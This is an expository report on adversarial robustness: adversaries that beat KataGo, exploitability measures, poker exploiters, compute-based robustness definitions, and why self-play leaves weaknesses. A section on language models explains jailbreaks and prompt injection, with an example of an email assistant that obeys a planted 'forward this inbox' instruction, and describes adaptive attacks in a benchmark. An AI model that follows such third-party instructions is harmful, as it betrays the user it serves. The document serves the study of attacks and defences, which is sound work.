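# Will automated attackers always outpace defences as AI models scale?

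## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers mostly study it from the attacking side. They take a finished system, search for inputs that break it, watch the developers repair it, and search again. Programs can now do much of that searching. Researchers don't yet know whether this will keep attackers ahead as both sides get more computing power, partly because "ahead" can mean several things.

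One example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, plays it far better than any person. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, the head start was worth 18.5 points and gave him an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. Shin also had five hours to think, while the program had 20 seconds a move. He won the match 2–1, although people in the Go world had expected him to lose and thought that even one win would be a success, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

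In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an opponent that beat the strongest KataGo network of its day in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games, with no head start. KataGo was playing at a setting they judge much stronger than the best human players. The same opponent loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. It is an adversary, an agent trained or built to make one particular victim fail. Its way of playing, called an adversarial policy, beats that victim through ordinary legal moves without being strong in general.

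### Games, strategies and best responses

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two scores add up to zero. A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in every possible position, and it may include some randomness. People who train programs usually call it a policy.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this should always throw paper, which wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of ½ − ¼ = +¼ a round. Always throwing paper is the best response to this player, meaning the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. But it loses to anyone who notices the habit and throws scissors every time. A best response doesn't require general skill, so it is much less surprising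 that an opponent can beat KataGo and lose to amateurs. A program whose developers have stopped training it is a fixed opponent, and an adversary is a rough attempt at the best response to it.

If a player throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, every reply by the opponent averages zero. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching strategy while the other keeps theirs. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whoever the opponent is. The value is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent's best response gains beyond that value. It is ¼ for the rock-heavy player and zero for the even mixture.

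But the guarantee is modest, because the even mixture also averages zero against someone who always throws rock, whom paper would beat every round. Beating typical opponents by as much as possible and losing as little as possible to the opponent best able to exploit the strategy are different aims, and training for one may not achieve the other. In Go, a strategy with the full guarantee exists in theory, but nobody can compute it because the game has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions.

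### How the Go programs learn and search

KataGo descends from AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its central component is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move (together written **p**) and a number *v* that forecasts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

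On its own, the network picks moves quickly, without looking ahead. The program adds a tree search, which follows imagined continuations of the game. At each step the search favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good forecasts so far, and moves that it has rarely tried. After examining a set number of positions, called visits, the program picks its move according to how often the search went down each branch. More visits make play slower and usually stronger. KataGo lost 97.3 percent of its games against the adversary while using 4,096 visits per move to the adversary's 600. For a later KataGo network, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold of superhuman play at 64 visits.

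The learning happens through self-play: the program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and knows only the rules. It plays both sides of a game, using search for every move, and then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

Here *z* is the result of the game and **π** gives the share of the search spent on each move. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match **π**. The full formula also has a term that stops the parameters from growing too large. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating the search, and the improved network makes the next search better.

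KataGo keeps this scheme and adds refinements that make it far more efficient. Even so, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train. A GPU-day is one day of computation on one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia V100. GPU-days are one measure of compute, the amount of calculation used, and the number of arithmetic operations is another.

In self-play, a program plays against itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent as modelling the other player with its own policy, with the roles reversed. There was some reason to hope this would produce a player without serious weaknesses, because each version has to cope with an opponent as good as itself, and mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. KataGo's losses to the adversary show that self-play in practice had not reached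 that equilibrium.

### Average-case strength and worst-case robustness

Suppose a driving system handles 9,999 of every 10,000 junctions correctly and fails only at the one where the stop sign has a certain sticker on it. Its average-case performance is 99.99 percent, but its worst-case performance is a crash. Anyone with those stickers can cause that failure at any junction they choose, because they can make a rare input common without changing the system.

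Worst cases matter even when nobody is malicious. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that one may want to know how a self-driving car handles the worst situation without believing that a real attacker would try to make it crash. An attack is then a way to measure worst-case behaviour, and the worst case is at least as bad as any failure the attack finds.

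Wang and colleagues asked whether gains in average-case performance automatically improve worst-case robustness. If they do, developers can expect weaknesses to disappear as they scale up and improve their systems. Go looks like a favourable setting for this. Tseng and colleagues note that Go programs far exceed human ability, that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that the game is already adversarial, so playing well should not conflict with resisting attack. A failure under these conditions weakens the hope that more capable systems will be more robust. It may not generalise to other systems, since Go programs may be unusually fragile, a possibility that Wang and colleagues raise.

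### Language models as targets

A language model produces text in response to a prompt. Here, an aligned model is one whose developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests and to follow its legitimate users. (Many writers use "aligned" more broadly, to mean that a system's goals are good.) Developers do this partly by training the model on examples of instructions and good answers, and partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

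Attacking such a model means finding an input that makes it do what this training was meant to prevent. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two settings. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a prompt so that the model gives, say, instructions for building a bomb. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. For example, an assistant program that reads someone's email might open a message containing the words "forward this inbox to the following address" and do it. The definition of alignment has to mention legitimate users because the model in this case follows an instruction from the wrong person.

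Moving from Go to language changes how an attack is judged and what a defender must do. The rules of Go determine who won, but someone has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful, and the answer depends on the method they use. Carlini and colleagues used a deliberately crude method, checking the output for words on a list. The defender also has to keep the model useful. A model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless, so the legitimate requests that a defence turns away count against it.

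### Measuring attacks and testing defences

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack makes the model fail. These two rates can differ greatly for the same model. If an attack works on 5 percent of attempts and the attacker can make 50 independent attempts at the same request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent.

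The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers collect attacks that work against a model and train the model on them until it resists. Replaying those attacks afterwards is a weak test because the model has already trained on them. A harder test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker develops against the defended system after the defence is fixed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, uses adaptive attacks. It rewrites its malicious text against whatever defence is in place, and if the defender trains a detector on the rewritten text, the same loop runs again on the new detector, which is why the paper describes the attacker as always moving last.

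That describes the test fairly, and often real use as well. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can repair it once an attack comes to light, and so takes the next turn. But between repairs the model stays the same while attackers work on it, and a copy that people have already downloaded may never get the repair.

A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that the system is vulnerable, whereas a failure shows only that one particular attack did not work. Carlini and colleagues warn against taking the failure of existing attacks as a sign that a model is safe.

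### Three meanings of "outpace"

Someone who says that attackers outpace defences may mean only that some successful attack always exists, which this report calls the existence claim. It is almost certainly true of Go programs. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo "must have weak spots" because the game is too complex for perfect play, but they add that these could be very hard to find. A flaw that would take a thousand years of searching to uncover satisfies the existence claim but is not a practical concern.

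The stronger claim is that a successful attack takes fewer resources than preventing it would. People who study conflict call this comparison the offence-defence balance. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness, two of which concern compute. A system has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary that beats it takes a great deal of compute, and high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by calculating more while it runs. The third definition concerns whether the program can be led into game-losing blunders that a human would not make, regardless of the resources involved.

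The amount of compute an adversary uses also distinguishes an attack from simply playing better. Anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search deeper. Wang and colleagues call this a "degenerate" attack, and they track the adversary's compute to rule it out.

The trend claim is that attacking gets cheaper relative to defending as both sides spend more. This is the version that bears on the future, because attackers with a cost advantage today will lose it if the trend favours defenders for long enough.

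The existence claim can be true while the cost and trend claims are false. Suppose a bank runs an assistant built on a language model. At first its developers use 100 units of compute on defence, and finding a successful attack takes at least 1,000 units. Some years later they use 1,000 units, and finding one takes at least 100,000. A successful attack exists at both dates, so the existence claim is true. The cost claim is false at both dates because attacking takes ten times as much compute as defending at first and a hundred times as much later. The trend claim is also false because that ratio has risen. The table compares the bank's assistant with two other invented systems that have the same defence budget.

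| Invented system | Defence cost, early → late | Cheapest attack, early → late | Attack cost ÷ defence cost | Cost claim | Trend claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank assistant | 100 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 100,000 | 10 → 100 | false | false |
| Shop assistant | 100 → 1,000 | 10 → 500 | 0.1 → 0.5 | true | false |
| Travel assistant | 100 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 2,000 | 10 → 2 | false | true |

The shop's attackers are well ahead, but their lead is shrinking. The travel company is ahead of its attackers, but it won't be for long if current trends continue. In all three cases, the attack takes more resources in absolute terms than it used to, so "harder to break than the last one" could describe the model in any of them.

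Real cases are harder to compare, mainly because people disagree about which resources to count for each side. For one of their defences, Tseng and colleagues compared the adversary's compute with all the compute used to train the defended program, both to play Go and to resist attack. Counting only the extra training for defence would lower the defender's total and make the attack look more demanding by comparison. Some defences, such as more search before every move, use extra compute each time the system runs, whereas an attacker may develop a method once and then use it a thousand times, or publish it. The compute needed for an attack also means little without a success rate, because an attack that works one time in a hundred usually takes much less compute to find than one that works nearly every time.

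## Measuring how exploitable an agent is

To compare the costs of attack and defence, researchers first need a measure of how badly a particular system can fail. For two-player zero-sum games they have one, exploitability, and it has an exact definition. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one, where σ is the strategy under test:

exploitability(σ) = max<sub>τ</sub> *u*(τ, σ) − *v*

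Here *u*(τ, σ) is the average score of an opponent who plays τ against σ, and the maximum runs over every strategy the opponent could choose. The last term, *v*, is the value of the game to the opponent.

For the rock-heavy player in the earlier example, the table shows how an opponent does by always making the same throw.

| Opponent always throws | Score against rock (½ of rounds) | Score against paper (¼) | Score against scissors (¼) | Average |
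|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

An opponent who varies their throws gets a weighted average of the numbers in the last column, which can't exceed the largest of them, 0.25. Because the value of the game is zero, this maximum is also the player's exploitability.

The same arithmetic works for Go. If the players take each colour equally often, neither has an advantage, so the value of the game is zero. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97.3 percent of its games, for an average score of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The KataGo network they attacked, at that amount of search, therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.946, where the maximum is 1.

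Published exploitability figures can differ by a factor of two simply because papers use different conventions. Researchers often add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and call the total NashConv. If two rock-heavy players meet, each could gain 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5. *StratFormer* (2026) halves the total to get a figure per player, while Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use "exploitability" to mean the total. Under either convention, the figure is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

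### What win rates and ratings miss

Developers more often judge a game program by its results against other programs, summarised as Elo ratings. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. On the usual scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a share 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of their games, so a player with a 200-point lead should win about 76 percent.

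Elo ratings assume transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) observes that people who use Elo tend to believe that ratings from enough varied games will settle at meaningful estimates of skill, but *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where transitivity fails and the ratings carry no information. Suppose a league has four players, three of whom always throw rock, always paper and always scissors, while the fourth throws each a third of the time. Everyone averages zero over the season, so all four get the same rating. Yet the first three have an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and the fourth has an exploitability of zero.

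Go has a loop of the same kind. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no three ratings can predict all three results. A rating also depends on which players are in the pool. If nobody has built the adversary yet, KataGo's rating doesn't reflect the weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an agent tested against a fixed set of opponents may score well by exploiting their quirks while being easy to exploit itself.

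Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players can bet any amount they have. Results are measured in big blinds, a big blind being a forced bet that opens each hand. In the 2016 computer poker championship, the margins in matches between the top three programs were less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. Lisý and Bowling then played a simple exploiter against several championship programs, including the second- and third-placed ones, and found that they could lose several big blinds a hand. Every program they tested could be made to lose more than the 0.75 big blinds a hand that a player loses by always folding immediately.

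A more recent example comes from *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for testing AI. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built an agent that searches before it moves and compared it with ByteRL, the reigning champion, which doesn't search. One version of the searching agent won 50.5 percent of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an exploiter against each agent. The exploiters won 90.1 percent of games against ByteRL and 61.9 percent against the searching agent. In the exploiter test, the searching agent searched less than it had against ByteRL but knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, which may have helped it. Still, a gap of 28 points is large for two programs that look equal in head-to-head play.

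### Exact computation, and why Go rules it out

Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the best response is a single-player problem that can be solved mechanically by working backwards from finished games, where the rules give the score. At each position where the fixed agent moves, the calculation averages the scores of the possible next positions, weighted by the agent's move probabilities, and where the exploiter moves, it takes the highest of those scores. The score calculated for the starting position is the best response's average score.

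Suppose the exploiter can open a very short game on the left or on the right. If it opens on the left, the agent makes a losing reply 60 percent of the time and a winning one 40 percent of the time, so the exploiter averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If it opens on the right, the agent makes a losing reply only 10 percent of the time, so the exploiter averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The best response is to open on the left, which scores 0.2. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that a single backward pass is enough to find this response, because the agent's strategy is fixed. Methods for computing an equilibrium have to go over the game many times, since each player's best strategy depends on the other's.

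In games with hidden cards, an exploiter can't see the agent's hand, so it has to make the same move in every situation that looks the same to it. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with a six-card deck, has only 936 information sets, and calculating exploitability exactly is routine for games of about this size. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports exact figures from a pass over the full game tree. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) introduced software that stores five larger test games about 1,000 times more compactly than their trees, so that ordinary computers can do the exact calculation. The software's running time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of information sets.

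Even if the work of computing exploitability grows only in proportion to the size of the game, Go is too large for it to be practical. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and poker researchers have computed exploitability for it. Free bet sizes raise the number to about 10<sup>160</sup>, and Go is larger still. Fixing KataGo's strategy removes the positions it would never enter, but not the exploiter's own choices. The exploiter has more than 300 legal moves at each of its first 20 turns, which makes over 10<sup>49</sup> lines of play before most of the game has been played. Each of those lines would also require running KataGo's search to find its reply.

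### Training an exploiter

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues replace the exhaustive calculation with a learned one. They first freeze the agent being tested so that it no longer learns. For its opponent, the frozen agent is then part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. A reinforcement learning algorithm that found the optimal way to act in that environment would have found the exact best response to the agent.

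They then train an exploiter on games against the frozen agent. Its network, search and training resemble AlphaZero's, but while AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict both sides' moves, the exploiter's search uses the frozen agent's network on the agent's turns. It therefore explores the moves this particular opponent is likely to make. In games with hidden cards, it also calculates the probability of each hidden hand from the agent's strategy and moves so far, then samples hands using those probabilities.

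Timbers and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with the exploiter's average score at the end of training, and call the result approximate exploitability. Other researchers use simpler exploiters without search for the same purpose. *Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, uses them to compare training algorithms.

The method worked well in games where Timbers and colleagues could check it. Against opponents that moved at random, the exploiter scored at least 95 percent as much as the best response in most of the games they tried. Against rough approximations of an equilibrium in seven small games, it scored between 94.9 and 99.9 percent as much.

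For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two agents in the style of AlphaZero. One, which they call MSE, learned to predict the final results of games, as AlphaZero did. The other, TD25, learned from what happened over the following 25 steps. TD25 won about 77 percent of the games between them. With each agent examining 800 positions before each move, the exploiter won roughly 40 percent of its games against TD25 and 20 percent against MSE. The researchers conclude that TD25, though stronger, was more exploitable, and that a developer who picked an agent by head-to-head results alone could deploy the more vulnerable one.

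The general warning is sound, but these two numbers only weakly support it. A copy of either agent would win half its games against the original. An exploiter that wins 20 or 40 percent does worse than that copy, so neither result shows that exploitability is above zero. The results show how far one training method got in a limited time, and a better method could change the ranking.

Timbers and colleagues later got much better results by training the exploiter on a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing difficulty. It first played an AlphaZero agent that examined a single position before each move, then the same agent examining 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report that this raised the exploiter's results to around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues, reading the published curves, put its win rate at 90 percent against the agent without search and 65 percent against the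 agent examining 800 positions. Those rates correspond to exploitabilities of at least 0.8 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 800-position agent plays at least as well as a top-200 professional, and possibly better than any human.

A curriculum probably helps because a new exploiter loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it gets little feedback on which moves are worth repeating. Against a weakened opponent, it wins occasionally and can build on those wins.

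### A failed attack may mean a weak attacker

An exploiter plays one of the game's legal strategies, so on average it can't score more than the best response. Its score is therefore a lower bound on the agent's true exploitability, which may be much higher. A low score may mean only that the exploiter was weak.

Lisý and Bowling give an example in which the right answer is known. A poker player calls every bet, whatever the cards. The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are on the table, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With the championship's stacks of 200 big blinds per player, this earns about 50 big blinds a hand.

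Lisý and Bowling's exploiter, called local best response, tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 two-card hands the opponent might hold. It picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming nobody bets again. Here is what it won under different restrictions against the player who always calls.

| What the exploiter could do | Betting rounds in which it could do so | Winnings (big blinds a hand) |
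|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 0 |
| Fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything | All four | 34 |
| Fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything | Last two only | 49 |
| Fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything | Last only | 50 |

The first test alone would have measured an exploitability of zero for one of the worst strategies in poker. The second test underestimates exploitability because the exploiter bets everything as soon as it is ahead, then sometimes loses when the remaining cards are dealt. Forbidding it to bet early fixes this, so in this case the exploiter with fewer options gives the better measurement.

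The same problem arises with serious opponents. Slumbot, the program that finished second in the 2016 championship, lost only about 0.012 big blinds a hand to the winner. Local best response won between 0.5 and 0.8 big blinds a hand from Slumbot when it could bet in every round, and about 4 when it couldn't bet until the third. The exploiter of Timbers and colleagues, which trained on more than 100 specialised processors, won 1.26, but it played a reconstruction of Slumbot, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a simple method with the right restriction won roughly three times as much as a general one that used a lot of computing power.

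Researchers deal with this by trying more than one attacker. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) builds three exploiters, each by a different method, and reports the result of the most successful one, which it still describes as a lower bound. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, because attack settings that worked well on one defence often failed on another. This is a reason to tune the attack to each new defence instead of reusing the settings that beat an earlier one.

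Falling scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. The exploiters won about 1 unit a round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly probably became less exploitable, but the scores would also have fallen if its remaining flaws had only become too subtle for this kind of exploiter to find.

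Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find, because it assumes an attacker who always finds the best response. Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies for Leduc hold'em: one that always folds, with an exploitability of 1, and a crude approximation of an equilibrium, with an exploitability of 1.01. Despite the similar scores, an agent trained to exploit each strategy had a harder time learning to beat the second. Comparing the resources attackers and defenders need therefore also requires measuring the effort it takes to find a flaw.

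### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues precisely define their three kinds of robustness for Go programs, and think the ideas behind them apply to AI systems more generally. They assume the attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its parameters.

A system is **human-robust** if letting a human of ordinary skill make some of its decisions would never consistently and intentionally lead to a substantially better outcome. The definition assumes an imagined observer who knows everything about the game in progress and can ask the human to step in at any moment.

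In this definition, the observer chooses the moment because a human who had to choose it would need to predict the program's blunders. The human gets no hindsight because anyone can avoid a mistake after seeing what it led to. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already lost, which can happen to block an attack, but they would stop doing so as they improved. The definition applies only to a stated set of opponents, such as those an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of compute.

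A human-robust program could still be highly exploitable if the only opponents that beat it use moves no human could answer. KataGo is not human-robust, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could almost always stop the attacks that Tseng and colleagues found.

**Training-compute robustness** puts a price on the attack. Let the victim π use a fixed amount of compute, *I*, for each move. Its robustness at level *p* is:

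*R*<sub>*p*</sub>(π) = the least compute that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − *p* of its games against π, while using no more than *I* per move

The level *p* is roughly the share of games the victim still wins, so at the 10 percent level the adversary has to win 90 percent. The limit on compute per move prevents the adversary from winning simply by searching deeper. Tseng and colleagues also divide by the compute used to train the victim, which gives a relative measure without units.

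The adversary that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the victim took 21,681 GPU-days, more than the earlier estimate. The victim's training-compute robustness at the 3 percent level is therefore at most 2,223 GPU-days, or about a tenth of the compute used to train it.

The figure is "at most" because it is defined by whichever possible training method needs the fewest resources. A successful attack proves that the resources it used are enough, but proving that fewer wouldn't work would mean trying every algorithm, curriculum and setting, which nobody can do. Experiments can therefore lower the upper bound but can't establish a lower bound. Testing with a trained exploiter underestimates exploitability and overestimates the resources an attack needs, so a poor attacker makes the victim look safer on both measures.

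The 50 percent level can also never exceed the compute used to train the victim, however well its developers defended it. An attacker can always repeat the victim's training run from the beginning and get an equally good player, which uses the same compute per move and wins half the games. If the attacker can copy the victim's parameters, the level falls to zero because the copy needs no training.

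This guarantee no longer holds when the adversary has to win more than half its games. The attacker can continue ordinary self-play until the result is strong enough. The compute this takes is another upper bound, but it may be far more than the victim's training used, or even infinite if self-play never produces a player that good. High win rates at a small fraction of the victim's compute are therefore the most informative results, because an attack that wins half its games after using nearly as much compute as the victim is little better than a copy of it.

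The absolute and relative figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a victim takes 20,000 GPU-days to train and the known attack that needs the least compute takes 2,000. For its successor, the figures are 40,000 and 3,000. Attack compute has risen by half, but it has fallen from 10 percent of the victim's training compute to 7.5 percent. Whether the defender appears to have made progress or lost ground therefore depends on which figure they report. Researchers face the same choice of figure when they measure the compute needed to attack language models.

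**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which a victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim uses more compute per move. For a set of adversaries, Tseng and colleagues use the slowest of these rates.

Tseng and colleagues judge whether a victim's win rate rises slowly with added search by comparing it with the victim's results against a copy of itself. The copy stays at 512 visits while the victim gets more and more search. If the victim needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat its own copy, it lacks this kind of robustness. The KataGo network that lost 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits still lost 72 percent at 10 million, about 2,400 times as much search. Extra search worked much better against some of the other adversaries. Those adversaries still took little compute to train, and a human could still have blocked them, so a program can do fairly well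 on this measure while failing the other two.

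## Why training against oneself leaves weaknesses

KataGo trained against itself for thousands of GPU-days and still ended up far from a Nash equilibrium. Mathematical results had given reason to hope for better. The oldest concerns fictitious play, a procedure George Brown published in 1951. In each round, a player finds the best response to the average of all the strategies used so far, then adds that response to the average. In two-player zero-sum games, the average's exploitability falls towards zero over many rounds.

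### The average settles while the latest strategy cycles

Suppose fictitious play on rock-paper-scissors starts with rock. When two throws would do equally well against the average of past throws, it switches to the one it didn't just use.

| Round | Throw | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the latest throw | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
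| 2 | Paper | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 2 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Rock | 3 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 9 | Rock | 4 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 1/9 |

After round 3, for example, the average is one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors both score ⅓ against it, so the procedure switches to scissors. An opponent who knows the latest throw can always beat it, however many rounds are played, but after 300 rounds the average's exploitability is only 1/300.

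The simplest kind of self-play leaves out the averaging and trains each new version against the latest one, so in rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper and rock replaces scissors. Whenever the developer stops, the released version loses every round to the one that would have come next. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* warns that in games with hidden information, naive self-play can produce strategies that are as exploitable as possible.

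Playing the average strategy is awkward with large neural networks, because a program would have to keep all its past versions, pick one at random before each game and use it to the end. An easier substitute, though one without fictitious play's guarantee, is to average the networks' parameters. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. Their running average covered roughly the last thousand training iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, it was stronger than the latest network at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suspect that it retains ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

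Cycling of this kind can't fully explain KataGo's losses. A rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable, but a perfect Go player could make the same move every time a position came up, because both players see the whole board.

### Positions and opponents that self-play never produces

The convergence proofs assume exact best responses, which take every possible line of play into account, but a neural network learns only from the games it plays. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Its training run included 163 million finished games. A type of position that arises once in a billion such games would probably never have come up, yet an opponent who knew how to steer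 towards it could reach it in every game.

In a position it hasn't seen in training, the network has to generalise from the positions it has seen. This often works, since otherwise self-trained programs would lose badly to humans, but nothing in the training checks that the network generalises correctly.

In self-play, the opponent also has the same blind spots. Suppose a Go network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe. When the program plays itself, the side that owns the group doesn't defend it, and the other side doesn't attack it because it relies on the same network. The group survives, so the result provides no signal to correct the rating. Search may not help much either, since the network determines which moves are explored first.

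An experiment with Ataraxos shows that a program can play worse when it assumes its opponent plays as it does. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses at the hidden pieces and plays out its options, using its own network for both sides. A penalty keeps the final choice close to what the network would have played without searching. The network had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it, but search without the penalty lowered the rating to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to the search overfitting to quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

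### Do the cycles shrink as players improve?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes an influential argument that these problems should fade at high levels of play. It represents all the strategies for a game as a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in loops. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again towards perfect play.

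They prove that the middle is enormous. Suppose two players each use their opening moves to signal a number, and whoever has the losing number, according to an agreed list, loses on purpose. If each player can signal *n* bits while either can still win, any pattern of wins and losses among 2<sup>*n*</sup> strategies can occur, including a single loop through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. In Go, players can signal at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on one half of the board, which allows a loop of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies.

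Nobody trying to win would play like this, and the proof doesn't show that the upper part is narrow. The evidence for that is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in nine different games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in human games from two chess sites by counting the rock-paper-scissors loops that pass through each strategy. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed over 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found that loops were most common at middling ratings.

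KataGo's defeats are hard to reconcile with a narrow upper part. In a simplified version of the model, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. Strategies that beat each other in a loop must therefore share a layer. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so all three belong to the same layer. Professionals belong there too, because they beat amateurs and lose to KataGo. The layer is not narrow, since it includes both amateurs and a program far stronger than any human.

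Supporters of the spinning-top claim could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play and that the narrowing happens at higher levels of skill. That may be right, but it makes the claim much less reassuring, because a program can then be far stronger than any human and still not be past the loops.

Human game records were likely to miss this because they contain hardly any strategies like the adversary's. Few people devote themselves to beating one player with methods that lose to everyone else. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves expected loops to affect algorithms more than humans, and they mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

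### Training against many opponents

One remedy is to train against a varied population instead of a single opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a widely used method of this kind. It keeps a collection of strategies, plays them against one another and finds an equilibrium of the game in which players can choose only from that collection. It then trains a best response to this equilibrium, adds it to the collection and repeats.

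In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with rock alone and add paper. With only those two, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so PSRO adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to choose among them at random with equal probability, which no strategy can exploit.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training makes steady progress if each new strategy has to beat everything in the population, provided the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. This works because a strategy that beats a whole layer must come from a higher one. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* suggests that a population of 50 is enough for human chess. Go has a loop of 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, too many for any population to cover, so there the method depends on having the right opponents in the population.

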